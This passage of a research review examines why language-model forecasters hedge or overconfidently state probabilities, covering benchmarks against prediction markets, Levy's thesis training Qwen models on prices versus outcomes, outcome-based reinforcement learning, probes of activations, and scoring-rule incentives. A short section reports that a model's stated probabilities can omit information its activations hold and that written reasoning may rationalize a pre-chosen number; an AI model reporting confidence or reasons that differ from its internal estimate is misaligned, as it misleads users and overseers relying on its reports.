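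Some of the base figures are unreliable because the two larger Llama base models gave readable answers only about 60% of the time, and the Mistral base model only 11%. The Qwen models and the smaller Llama models gave readable answers at least 91% of the time, but the two families still moved in opposite directions. Cho and Koshiyama suggest that Qwen's developers put more weight on truthfulness and Llama's on helpfulness, but haven't tested this.

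The score can't detect hedging, because a model that gave every success 60% and every failure 40%, whatever the evidence, would score a perfect zero. The comparison does show that fine-tuning has no single effect on the probabilities models state, so a finding about one developer's models may not hold for another's.

### Known answers and the timing of feedback

Alur and colleagues suspected that RLHF pushes forecasts toward 50%. The rise in token probabilities after fine-tuning doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a model can put nearly all its probability on one answer letter on a multiple-choice exam and still state cautious probabilities for events next year. Few of the fine-tuning experiments tested forecasts.

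These studies also don't isolate the timing of feedback. The correct answer to an exam question exists before the model replies, so a developer doesn't have to wait for it. Preference training rewards answers without checking outcomes, but it also differs from training on correct answers in its data, its algorithm and the form of its reward, any of which could explain a difference in confidence. Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO produced very different calibration even though both used the same correct answers, which shows that such effects can be large.

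To isolate the effect of timing, researchers would need to train copies of one model with the same forecasting questions, evidence and proper scoring rule, changing only whether the target comes from before or after the outcome.

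## Whether released models hedge

Tests of released models on real forecasting questions have found hedging in some cases and overconfidence in others. None of these tests varied the models' training, so they can show whether a model hedges but not why. A model may hedge because it was rewarded before outcomes were known, but also because it has little evidence, follows a written rule, or belongs to a system that averages several forecasts.

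### Forecasts beside a market price

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark that asks language models about events before they happen. The questions come from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 80 cents implies a probability of about 80%. Every model received the same news articles and the latest prices, so it could have matched the market by copying the price from its prompt.

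On a sample of 100 events, most models stayed close to the market but usually gave less extreme probabilities. Llama 4 Scout rarely gave near-certain forecasts, even when the market was near certainty. GPT-5 and Grok 4 followed the market more closely. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes gave probabilities slightly above the market price when that price was 50 to 60 cents, but it also avoided very high probabilities.

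Because the comparison covered only outcomes that came true, even a well-calibrated model could appear to hedge. Suppose the market gives each of 100 outcomes a 95% chance, a model gives each 88%, and 88 of them happen. The model is perfectly calibrated and the market is overconfident. A chart of the 88 outcomes that happened would still show the model below the market every time, and it would leave out the 12 that didn't happen, for which the model's forecasts were more accurate.

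The full benchmark suggests that some of the caution was sound. Across 1,367 events, the five models that Yang and colleagues highlight had calibration errors between 0.041 and 0.067, compared with 0.069 for the market. GPT-5's Brier score was about the same as the market's (0.184 against 0.187). Llama 4 Scout is more likely to be hedging. Its calibration error of 0.060 was lower than the market's, but its Brier score of 0.219 was much worse. Most of that gap is probably because it separated likely events from unlikely ones less well than the market prices in its prompt did. A model can be well calibrated and still hedge if it makes poor use of such good evidence.

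*TimeSeek* (2026) compared ten models' forecasts with market prices and found that the models were most competitive when the price was near 50% and least competitive when it was far from 50%. When a Claude model's forecast differed from the price by more than 20 percentage points, it beat the market on 81% of the questions priced near 50% but on only 20% of those priced far from it. If the price is 95%, a forecast that differs by that much has to be below 75%. The losses on questions priced far from 50% therefore came mostly from forecasts that were closer to 50% than the price was, or on the other side of 50%.

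Traders may simply have had more recent news than the models. In Prophet Arena, several models beat the market when they forecast far in advance, but the market overtook them in the final hours as traders reacted to events. A model that hasn't seen the latest news should be less certain than a trader who has.

### An early report of hedging

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, had already suggested that safety training makes models hedge. They built a system that searched for news and used versions of GPT-4 to forecast questions from five public forecasting platforms. In their validation data, the system beat the combined forecast of the platforms' users when that forecast was between 30% and 70%. When the users' forecast was within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, the system's Brier score was 0.04 worse than theirs, because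 the system rarely gave low probabilities.

The system was well calibrated overall, and most of its remaining error came from underconfidence. Events it gave a very low probability happened even less often than predicted, and events it gave a very high probability happened even more often. This is direct evidence that its forecasts were too moderate, but the researchers suggested safety training as a possible cause without testing it.

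Other design choices could each have kept their system's final probability away from 0% and 100%. Its main prompt included instructions to consider historical base rates and check for overconfidence. The system then combined six forecasts, three of which came from a model trained on targets averaged with the crowd's forecasts.

### Overconfidence without news

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five models 300 Kalshi questions that closed after the models' training data ended. The models saw each question and its rules but no news or prices. The prompt told them to be calibrated, yet all five were overconfident:

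| | Average confidence | Accuracy | Wrong when over 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 32.4% |

Nel also reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2, but this figure is probably wrong. GPT-5.2 was supposed to give a yes-or-no answer and then its confidence that the answer was "yes". It gave a number above 50% for 299 of the 300 questions. If those numbers had all been its confidence in "yes", its accuracy would have been about 40%, because only about 40% of the events happened. Its accuracy was 65%, so it must often have answered "no" and then given its confidence in "no". The table avoids this problem because it treats a 10% chance of "yes" as 90% confidence in "no".

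Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have used the scale mostly as the prompt asked, so we can estimate its calibration slope. Events it put at about 95% happened 70% of the time, and events it put at about 5% happened 19% of the time. Across all ten bins that Nel reports, the slope is roughly 0.5, so instead of hedging, the model gave log-odds about twice as large as they should have been.

Whether models are overconfident or underconfident can depend on the prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models were typically overconfident, especially about events they considered likely. But when prompted to write the forecast as a narrative, two Claude Sonnet models gave about a 50% chance to events that happened about 80% of the time.

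Whether a model hedges can also depend on the questions. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), the same model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of public statistics. If training had simply taught this model to move every forecast toward 50%, it should have been underconfident on both.

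*FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) tested four models on the tournament's 104 matches. The models made similar predictions and couldn't beat the betting market, but their calibration differed sharply.

### When thin evidence looks like hedging

A model with little information about a case should answer close to the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on 3,000 Polymarket questions, again without news. On questions settled after the cutoff date, the Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. Always giving the base rate would have scored about 0.216, so the models had some information about the individual cases, but not much.

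The researchers describe the models' forecasts as hedged because different models made more similar errors on events too recent to be in their training data. Among the Claude models, the average correlation between squared errors rose from 0.53 on older events to 0.75 on newer ones. But shared ignorance could produce the same result. If four calibrated models know only the question, they will all answer near the base rate and miss by similar amounts.

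They also split the Brier score of the Opus forecasts into its parts. On the newer events, poor calibration accounted for only 0.012 of the total of 0.193, so correcting probabilities that were too cautious or too bold could have improved the score only to about 0.181. Most of the penalty came from not knowing which events would happen.

### What a model knows and what it reports

Researchers would have to compare a model's stated probability with its internal estimate to detect hedging directly. Sarfati and colleagues tried something close to this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B. The company Eternis trained this small model to forecast, using rewards based on verifiable answers. The model writes a short answer to an open question about the news and states the probability that the answer is correct.

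The model was overconfident. Its confidence averaged about 50%, but only about 37% of its answers were correct. Answers given with 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those given with 75% confidence were right 44% of the time. The forecasting stage of its training based rewards on known answers, so early feedback in that stage can't explain the overconfidence. Some of it may have come from Qwen3 8B, the model Eternis started from.

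The researchers then trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). They left the forecaster unchanged and trained the probe to predict whether each answer would prove correct. The probe's calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the forecaster's stated probabilities. Both gave the correct answer a higher probability than the incorrect one in about 76% of pairs.

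The probe had learned from thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, so its calibration may have come from those marks. It therefore doesn't show that the model believes the probe's figure and exaggerates when it states a probability. The stated probabilities ranked the answers just as well as the probe did, so developers might have calibrated them equally well by correcting them with the same data. In a separate test on mathematics problems, the researchers corrected a model's stated confidence in this way, and its calibration error was slightly lower than the probe's (0.125 against 0.143). Calibration also depended on the probe's design. One type ranked forecasts well but remained overconfident, so a probe's output isn't simply a readout of the model's belief.

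GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, provides better evidence that a model's stated probabilities can leave out information its activations contain about whether an answer is correct. A probe of its activations ranked its answers correctly in 78% of pairs, compared with 69% for its stated probabilities. The probe kept a clear advantage after the researchers removed cases in which the model's reasoning had already revealed a probability. Stretching or shrinking the stated probabilities could not have closed this gap, because it would not change their order.

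Comparing a model's stated probabilities with a probe's could also test for hedging. If the model hedges, its stated probabilities would be closer to the base rate than the probe's, and the probe's would match the outcomes better. In Eternis-Forecaster's more confident answers, the stated probabilities were farther from the base rate than the probe's.

A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it chose a number. A larger version of Eternis-Forecaster stated similar confidence whether it answered immediately or reasoned first (the correlation was 0.90). The researchers also removed one news article at a time from the smaller model's prompt. In 23% of the cases where this moved the forecast by more than five points, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. When a model such as o3 writes that it is lowering a forecast "to hedge", it may therefore be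 explaining a number it had already chosen.

### Averages that come out too moderate

Many forecasting systems run a model several times and average its forecasts. Like the superforecasters' median, the average can be too moderate even if every forecast is calibrated.

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives the example of a basket that holds a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks a coin at random and flips it, and it lands heads. A two-headed coin always lands heads and a fair coin does so half the time, so this result doubles the odds that the coin is two-headed, from 1:1 to 2:1. A forecaster who sees the flip should therefore give a probability of 2/3 that the coin is two-headed.

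If a second forecaster also says 2/3, the average of the two forecasts is 2/3. That is the right combined forecast if both saw the same flip. If they saw separate flips of the same coin, the two heads double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, and the right forecast is 4/5.

When the forecasters see separate flips and the results differ, the average is also too moderate. The forecaster who sees tails knows the coin is fair and says 0, while the one who sees heads says 2/3. Their average is 1/3, but the right answer is 0. Over many draws, each forecaster is perfectly calibrated, yet coins with an average forecast of 2/3 are two-headed 80% of the time, and coins with an average of 1/3 never are.

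*Extremizing* corrects this by moving the average away from 50%. With the stretching formula introduced earlier, a factor of 2 turns 2/3 into exactly 4/5. It turns 1/3 into 1/5, which is closer to the right answer of 0 but still too high. If both forecasters had seen the same flip, the same factor would have made a correct forecast overconfident. The best factor depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, which can't be inferred from their forecasts alone.

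Extremizing can also push a forecast the wrong way, because it moves forecasts away from 50% when the evidence may be moving them away from a different base rate. Suppose only 10% of new products succeed, and two analysts with independent evidence each give one product a 30% chance. Each analyst's evidence has raised the odds from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of about 3.9. Together, the evidence raises the odds to about 1.65:1, a 62% chance. Extremizing the analysts' 30% average by a factor of 2 lowers it to 16%.

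Averaging probably explains part of the hedging that Alur and colleagues found. Their system averaged ten runs, and each run chose its own searches, so different runs could find different evidence. The best stretching factor for the system's forecasts was 2.27, compared with 1.72 for the superforecasters' forecasts. The roughly eight superforecasters per question probably shared less evidence than ten runs of the same model did, so averaging should have left less to correct in the model's forecasts. The model's higher factor is therefore some evidence that the individual runs hedged too.

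But rescaling forecasts doesn't always help. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Platt scaling, a common method of adjusting log-odds, slightly worsened GPT-5.1's Brier score on questions from May to July 2026.

### Caveats and written rules

Complaints about hedging often concern wording rather than probabilities. Horn (2026), in *Performative faux-sophisticated hedging and minor reflexive disagreeableness in frontier models*, writes that models from OpenAI and Anthropic often add a caveat or a small disagreement when the right answer is simply yes or no. In Horn's example, Claude Opus 5.5 rejects the literal claim but says "a weaker version of it is plausible and worth taking seriously".

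This is one user's observation, and Horn doesn't count how often such caveats appear or how often they are justified. If the original claim is false as literally stated and the weaker one is plausible, the model's answer is precise. It is hedging only if the evidence supports the original claim.

Horn suggests that the models may be trying to avoid flattering users, that they may be imitating the way knowledgeable people talk, or that reinforcement learning may have rewarded caveats. If raters liked caveats because they seemed thoughtful, early feedback would have taught the models to hedge. The models could also have picked up the style from the text they first learned from, before anyone rated their answers.

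Written rules may also cause hedging. OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. A rule about caution or directness can affect training through raters' instructions, the prompts given to models that grade answers, or the example answers that a model learns to copy. InstructGPT's evasive answer about the cannonball and the pumpkin may have come from such a rule, since OpenAI had told its contractors to reward epistemic humility. The contractors gave early feedback, but the rule influenced which answers they preferred. If OpenAI had told them to reward a clear best guess, equally early feedback could have taught the model to be more direct.

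Prompting is a less dependable remedy. Alur and colleagues found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging, and Nel told models to be calibrated but found them still overconfident.

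## Forecasters trained on market prices and on final outcomes

Released models differ in too many ways for anyone to trace their hedging to the timing of a reward. Forecasting experiments come closer to a direct test. Prediction markets put a price on an event long before its outcome is known, so developers can train one forecaster on the price, which is early feedback, and another on the outcome. If early feedback teaches hedging, the forecaster trained on prices should hedge more. The experiment closest to this comparison, in an Oxford thesis, found the opposite, though probably not because of timing.

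### Three labels for one forecast

Lee and colleagues built a small mathematical model of the choice around their SpaceX example, with a forecast in December, initial tests in February and the flight in March. The right December forecast depends on the chance of good news from the tests (*π*), the chance of success after good news (*β*) and the chance of success after bad news (*α*):

P(success) = *πβ* + (1 − *π*)*α*

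Suppose there is a 50% chance of good news, and the flight succeeds 90% of the time after good news and 20% of the time after bad news. The right forecast in December is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. Developers never see this number, so they have to use the December price, the February price or the outcome as the training label.

If traders judge all these chances correctly, the December price is 55%, the February price is 90% or 20%, and the outcome is 1 or 0. Each of these labels averages 0.55 over many such questions, so a model that minimizes its squared distance from any one of them would learn to predict 55%, as in the informed-grader argument. The labels differ only in how far chance moves them from 55% on a single question. The December price doesn't move at all, the February price is 35 percentage points away, and the outcome is 45 or 55 points away.

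Real traders make mistakes, and Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds. Errors that depend on which traders happened to take part average out over many markets, but errors that traders share don't. Suppose traders think good news is 70% likely instead of 50%, and overestimate the flight's chances by five percentage points after either kind of news. The February price is then 95% or 25%, and the December price is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 25% = 74%.

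Every December price is now 19 points too high, and collecting more of them doesn't help. February prices average 60%, because the news really is good only half the time. The traders' mistake about the news has dropped out, leaving only their five-point error about the flight. Outcomes have no such error but vary the most. If a developer estimates the true chance by averaging the labels of several similar events, the typical errors (the square root of the average squared error) are:

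| Similar events | December price | February price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 points | 35 points | 50 points |
| 10 | 19 points | 12 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 19 points | 6 points | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 19 points | 5 points | 2 points |

Lee and colleagues simulated three patterns of trader error and found the same tradeoff between bias and random variation. The first price had the most bias and the least random variation, the outcome had the least bias and the most random variation, and the later price fell in between. The first price was the best label when there were few similar events, and the outcome was best when there were many. The later price could beat both when the number of events was moderate and traders had badly misjudged how the interim news would turn out. When prices were more biased, outcomes became the best label with fewer events.

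This is hard to apply to real training because no two questions are alike. The United States elects a president once every four years, under different circumstances each time. A model may learn something about elections from other countries' votes, but nobody can say how many "similar events" those votes count as. The simulation also averages labels directly instead of training a language model, so it describes the quality of the labels, not what a model would learn from them.

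The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also describes the choice between outcomes and prices as a trade-off between variance and bias. It lists thin trading, herding and traders' mistakes as sources of error in prices. These errors will teach a model to hedge if they keep prices too close to the base rate, but if the market overreacts to news, the model will learn to be overconfident.

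### Why prices alone make the market hard to beat

Suppose the December price is 55%, but the model has evidence from the test schedule that justifies 65%. If the penalty is the squared distance from the price, it is 0.01 for reporting 65% and zero for reporting 55%. If the penalty is the Brier score on the outcome, it is 0.01 higher on average for reporting 55% than for reporting 65%. Training on prices therefore teaches the model to ignore evidence that traders don't have. This produces hedging when the price is closer to the base rate than the model's own evidence justifies.

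A model trained only on prices could still beat the market slightly. It can't predict the random errors in individual prices, so it learns the typical price for each kind of question, which may be more accurate than any single price. But it also learns the errors that traders share.

Lee and colleagues therefore recommend using prices together with outcomes. They describe a method from Halawi and colleagues that counted any forecast between 60% and 75% as correct if the market price was 60% and the event happened. Developers could also reward outcomes but penalize forecasts that are far from the price, less heavily when few people had traded. Or they could put the price in the prompt and let the model learn when to depart from it.

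Lee and colleagues suggest using a model's own later forecast as the label when there is no market price. A second forecast made in December would add nothing, but one made after a model reads the February news contains new information. This could extend training to questions that never get a clean answer, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education. It would also be early feedback, graded by a language model.

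### Levy's arithmetic test

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried both kinds of label. The thesis begins with a task where the true probabilities are known. Levy took school mathematics problems whose answers lie between 25 and 75 and trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters on them in three ways:

- In the *regular* version, the model earned more the closer it came to the right answer, as if a developer knew the true probability of each event.
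- In the *randomized* version, Levy treated the right answer as a percentage chance and drew a label of 100 or 0. A problem whose answer was 60 had a 60% chance of the label 100.
- In the *format-only* version, the model earned a reward for laying out its reply correctly and nothing for the answer itself.

The randomized reward is still highest on average for the right answer. If the right answer is 60, replying 60 has an expected squared error of 0.24 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while replying 75 has an expected squared error of about 0.26. But 75 scores better whenever the label is 100, which is 60% of the time, so the model has to learn from rewards that are often higher for the wrong reply.

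Levy then counted how many replies matched the original answers. The regular version got about 75% right and the format-only version 67.5%. The randomized version averaged about 65% after 512 examples, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points between runs. Levy concluded that the noise was usually "actively harmful".

The gap between 65% and 67.5% is one standard deviation, so the evidence of harm is weak. Of the first two randomized runs, one ended closer to the regular version and the other closer to the format-only version, depending on the random draws. The stronger finding is that the model learned little or nothing on average from 512 noisy labels, while 512 exact labels clearly helped. This fits the table above, which shows that a single outcome is a very poor guide to a probability.

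### Training on 512 market prices

Levy next trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the 512 Polymarket questions with the highest trading volume. Each prompt contained the question, its rules and a short news summary written by another language model, Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro. The label was the market price when Levy collected the summary, so the models received fairly well-informed feedback that didn't depend on the final outcome.

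The reward was negative cross-entropy, which is highest when the forecast equals the price. The models saw each question once, and Levy used the last 128 for validation. Averaged over two runs for each size, the scores were:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | −1.661 | −0.415 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.975 | −0.305 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.995 | −0.406 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model without this training, scored −0.62. A forecaster who always says 50% scores −0.693 whatever the price. The small models began below that score and finished well above it, so training on prices didn't teach them to answer 50%.

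The scores alone don't rule out that the models just moved their forecasts toward a lower base rate. If the average price had been 10%, a forecaster who always said 10% could have scored about −0.33. Levy compared the models with Claude, not with a constant forecast. But the trained models still responded to what they read, sometimes too strongly. One question was whether a ceasefire between Israel and Iran would break by 11 July. The model answered 100% when the market price was 0.6%, because according to the summary, incorrectly, the market must already have settled as "yes".

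All three model sizes ended at about the same level. Levy thinks this is because the short summaries contained too little information for a larger model to use. When Levy provided longer summaries, the trained models improved somewhat and Claude improved much more.

### Training on outcomes that ended at 50%

Levy also tried training on final outcomes, using resolved questions from the forecasting sites Manifold and Metaculus. The models could make up to five requests to read Wikipedia articles as they stood before the forecast date, instead of being given a ready-made summary. The models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, consistently settled on 50% for every question, which gives a Brier score of 0.25. Levy attributes this to outcomes being too noisy to learn from at this scale.

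The forecasts of the models trained on early prices moved away from 50%, while those of the models trained on outcomes moved to 50%. The simple argument about early feedback implies the opposite.

Unless the questions were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", the reward favoured always forecasting the base rate over always forecasting 50%, and an informed forecast over either. For example, if 35% of the questions had resolved as "yes", a model that always said 35% would have had a Brier score of about 0.23, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The models didn't find even this improvement, the simplest available. The training therefore failed to teach them what it rewarded, and their results don't show that outcome feedback rewards hedging.

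Besides their labels, the price and outcome runs also differed in where the questions came from, how the models got their evidence, and how they were scored. Wikipedia is often a poor source of recent news, and Levy mentions that its interface could be down or limit the number of requests. Levy scored the price-trained models by how close they came to market prices, not by what happened, so the thesis doesn't show how well they predicted events.

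In a note dated 25 October 2026, Levy added another reservation, about not having removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, found that this division makes forecasts of uncertain events overconfident. Levy regrets keeping it and believes it weakens the thesis's outcome-based results, including the randomized arithmetic test. The distortion pushes forecasts toward 0% or 100%, so it doesn't explain why the Wikipedia models settled on 50%. But it means that neither experiment was a sound test of training on outcomes with a proper scoring rule.

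Levy regrets that the validation questions weren't from a later period than the training questions, but thinks this made little difference to the price results. Four of the 512 short summaries also contained the market price or a figure close to it. Levy calculates that these could change the gap between two models' average scores by at most 0.039, averaging over all 512 questions. If all four were among the 128 validation questions, the limit would be about 0.16, which is still smaller than the gap between Claude and the trained models.

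### Outcome training that worked

Other researchers have trained forecasters on outcomes without their forecasts ending up at 50%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 10,000 resolved Polymarket questions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score on the final outcome. In a larger experiment, they added about 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles.

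They tested the models on 1,265 later Polymarket questions. The most accurate model used ReMax, a reinforcement learning method that subtracts a baseline from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With the 10,000 market questions alone, it reached a Brier score of 0.199. The results with the larger dataset were:

| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
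| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training on outcomes improved both accuracy and calibration, and made a small model more accurate than o1, which was probably ten to a hundred times its size. Market prices were still far better forecasts overall. But the ReMax model had learned some things that prices left out, which training it to copy prices would not have rewarded. When Turtel and colleagues simulated a one-share bet on every question, the model's bets cost $433 and made a profit of $52. Nearly all the profit came from questions priced between 40% and 60%, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When the market was very confident, betting against it did no better than chance.

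The main problem in this study was overconfidence. With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For a question about whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press appearance, the model's output described this as "improbable" and gave a forecast of 0.000. Without the division by the standard deviation, the share of extreme forecasts fell to 7.9%, but some answers contained gibberish or switched between English and Chinese. With penalties for such text and the larger dataset, the share was 13.1%.

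Extreme forecasts are sometimes reasonable. One test question was whether London's highest temperature on a given day would fall between 37 and 38 degrees Fahrenheit, and a forecast below 10% is often right for such a narrow range. A forecast of exactly zero is harder to defend when the event could happen.

Outcome training can also work with fewer questions. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 5,120 generated questions, using GRPO without the division. On 293 Metaculus questions, training lowered the model's Brier score from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. The original model was barely better than always forecasting 50%, which makes it a useful comparison with Levy's failed run. Asking the original model seven times and taking the median improved its Brier score only to 0.239, so most of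 the gain came from training.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published in March 2026, directly checks for hedging. The forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on the outcomes of about 10,000 questions, again without the division. On Mantic's test scale, perfect foresight scores 100 and always answering 50% scores 0. Always answering 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that resolved as "yes" in the previous tournament, scores 22.3. Training on outcomes raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8, further above the scores of both constant forecasts.

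Mantic's model received a research summary for each question and tools for describing a probability distribution over dates. Training improved a version without either by only about 3 points instead of 7. Poor evidence may therefore have contributed to the failure of Levy's Wikipedia run.

The 2026 blog post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting*, apparently by Levy, describes a switch from training on Polymarket prices, as in the thesis, to training on real outcomes. The new model, DeepSeek V3.1, is much larger and had access to archived web pages, news, search trends and financial data from before each forecast date. According to the post, the trained model beat large commercial models on 100 Metaculus questions, and its scores were still improving when training stopped. *AlphaBet* (2026), another forecasting agent that learns from real outcomes, uses the 106-billion-parameter model GLM-4.5-Air.

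The post also reports a drawback of price training that the thesis didn't test. Training on busy markets quickly improved forecasts on questions like those in the training data, but the improvement carried over poorly to other types. Its author suspects that the model learned to look for other people's forecasts online instead of reasoning for itself, which doesn't work for questions that few people have discussed. The post gives no figures for this claim. If the claim is right, a developer who wants good forecasts about an obscure coffee machine would gain little from training on election markets.

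### How outcome training can end at 50% or at certainty

Xu and colleagues warn that rewarding a model only on outcomes may, in some set-ups, encourage it to answer with the base rate. Noise could have this effect even though the scoring rule favours informed forecasts, as a simple example shows.

Suppose an untrained model picks the right side of 50% on 60% of questions but always states 90% confidence in its choice. Its average Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. The score improves to 0.25 if the model gives 50% every time, and to 0.24 if it keeps picking sides but states 60% confidence. Eight-ninths of the possible improvement therefore comes from becoming less confident, and only the last ninth depends on picking the right side more often than not.

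That last ninth is also harder to detect. It takes about 96 questions for the average advantage of forecasting 50% over 90% to reach two standard errors above zero, but about 384 for the advantage of 60% over 50%. A model trained on little data could easily learn to stop being overconfident without learning which side to favour.

GRPO can then keep the model at 50%, because once all 16 attempts give that answer, they earn the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. This may have happened in Levy's Wikipedia run, but the thesis gives too little detail about the course of training to confirm it.

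More data helps a model move away from predicting 50%, but repeating the same data can push it toward certainty. Turtel and colleagues showed their model each Polymarket question only once, in order of date, because further passes led to severe overfitting. A model that has already learned how an event turned out gets the best score by answering 0% or 100%, which teaches it nothing about the next event.

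Chance can also produce extreme forecasts, even if the model doesn't memorize individual answers. Suppose one kind of event happens 70% of the time, and the training data contain three examples. There is a 34% chance that all three happened (0.7³). If they all did, a model that recognizes this kind of event and is trained until it fits the data closely will forecast 100%. Lee and colleagues suggest stopping training early to prevent this, but stopping too early could leave the model's forecasts near 50%.

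The number of attempts per question also matters. In a very large group, the 2026 blog post explains, one attempt will say 0% and another 100%, so one of the two extremes always earns the highest reward. The author found this to be a serious problem in small models, whose attempts vary more, and a lesser problem in large ones. To reduce it, the post recommends asking when something will happen instead of whether it will happen by a certain date. Lowering the learning rate during training also helps, because the model then averages over the luck in many outcomes instead of reacting strongly to the latest one.

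Price labels make both failures less likely. If the market price is 60%, a forecast of 60% always scores better than one of 50%, so the model doesn't need hundreds of examples to learn the difference. And if the question is repeated in training and the model memorizes the label, it learns to forecast 60%, not 100%. This could explain why 512 prices were enough to improve Levy's small models, while outcome training succeeded in studies that used at least 5,000 questions.

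## Rewards that pay for boldness only when it proves right

Developers who can wait for the outcome don't need an extra reward for bold forecasts to reduce hedging. A proper scoring rule already gives a bold forecast a higher expected score when the evidence justifies it, and a cautious forecast a higher one when it doesn't.

We can compare a forecaster's Brier score with that of someone who always says 50% and so scores 0.25 on every question. Halawi and colleagues treat that score as the unskilled baseline. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens, which is 0.24 better than the baseline. If the event doesn't happen, it scores 0.81, which is 0.56 worse. When the true chance is 90%, the average improvement is 0.9 × 0.24 − 0.1 × 0.56 = 0.16. When the true chance is only 60%, the same forecast is 0.08 worse than the baseline on average.

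| Forecast | If the event happens | If it doesn't | Average when the true chance is 60% | Average when the true chance is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +0.09 | −0.11 | +0.01 | +0.07 |
| 75% | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.01 | +0.14 |
| 90% | +0.24 | −0.56 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| 100% | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.15 | +0.15 |

The honest forecast has the best average in both of the last two columns. The shop trial justifies a 90% forecast for the coffee machine, so a model that hedges to 60% gives up more than half of the possible improvement.

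A forecast of 90% beats the baseline only if the true chance is above 70%, which is halfway between 50% and 90%. The same halfway rule applies to every forecast above 50%, so a model can't raise its average score by being bold at random.

The score rewards weak evidence very little, though. On average, an honest forecast improves the score by the square of its distance from 50%, which is 0.16 for a forecast of 90% but only 0.01 for one of 60%.

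Subtracting the baseline doesn't affect which forecast is best. Developers could compare the model with the base rate or a market price instead, as long as the model's answer can't influence the figure they choose.

### Bonuses without penalties

Suppose the developers reward the gains in the table but never subtract the losses. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 90% now earns 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.144 on average, and a forecast of 100% earns 0.15. A model trained this way should say 100% whenever it thinks success is more likely than failure, whether it puts the chance at 51% or 95%, and 0% otherwise.

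For the same reason, *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) expects a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to be overconfident.

Adding even a small bonus for bold forecasts that come true to a proper score encourages exaggeration. Suppose developers use the Brier score but add 0.05 whenever a forecast of 90% or more comes true. A model that believes an event is 80% likely has an average penalty of 0.16 if it reports 80%. Reporting 90% raises the penalty to 0.17, but the bonus offsets 0.04 of that on average, so the model scores better by exaggerating. It gets its best average score by reporting 90% whenever it believes the probability is between about 71% and 90%.

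*Narrow Decision Models* also describes a fix for the right-or-wrong reward. The model picks an option at random according to its own probabilities. Its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability it gave that option. If the model gives success 90% and picks it, the reward is 0.1 when success is right and −0.9 when it is wrong. With a true chance of 60%, that averages −0.30, so training makes the model less likely to say "success". When the model's probabilities match the true ones, every option's reward averages zero, and training no longer shifts the probabilities on average. The expected update is exactly half the update for lowering the Brier score directly.

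### Contests with a single winner

Alongside their reputational theory of hedging, Ottaviani and Sørensen propose a contest theory that predicts forecasters will exaggerate. In the contest, many forecasters submit a figure at the same time, and whoever turns out to be closest wins the prize.

In a very large contest, the value of a forecast is the chance that it is exactly right, divided by the density of rivals who would also be right. Rivals' forecasts cluster around the common expectation, so a forecaster who wins with an unusual figure shares the prize with fewer people. The chance of being right barely changes near the honest forecast, so a forecaster who moves slightly away from the crowd loses almost no accuracy and immediately faces less competition.

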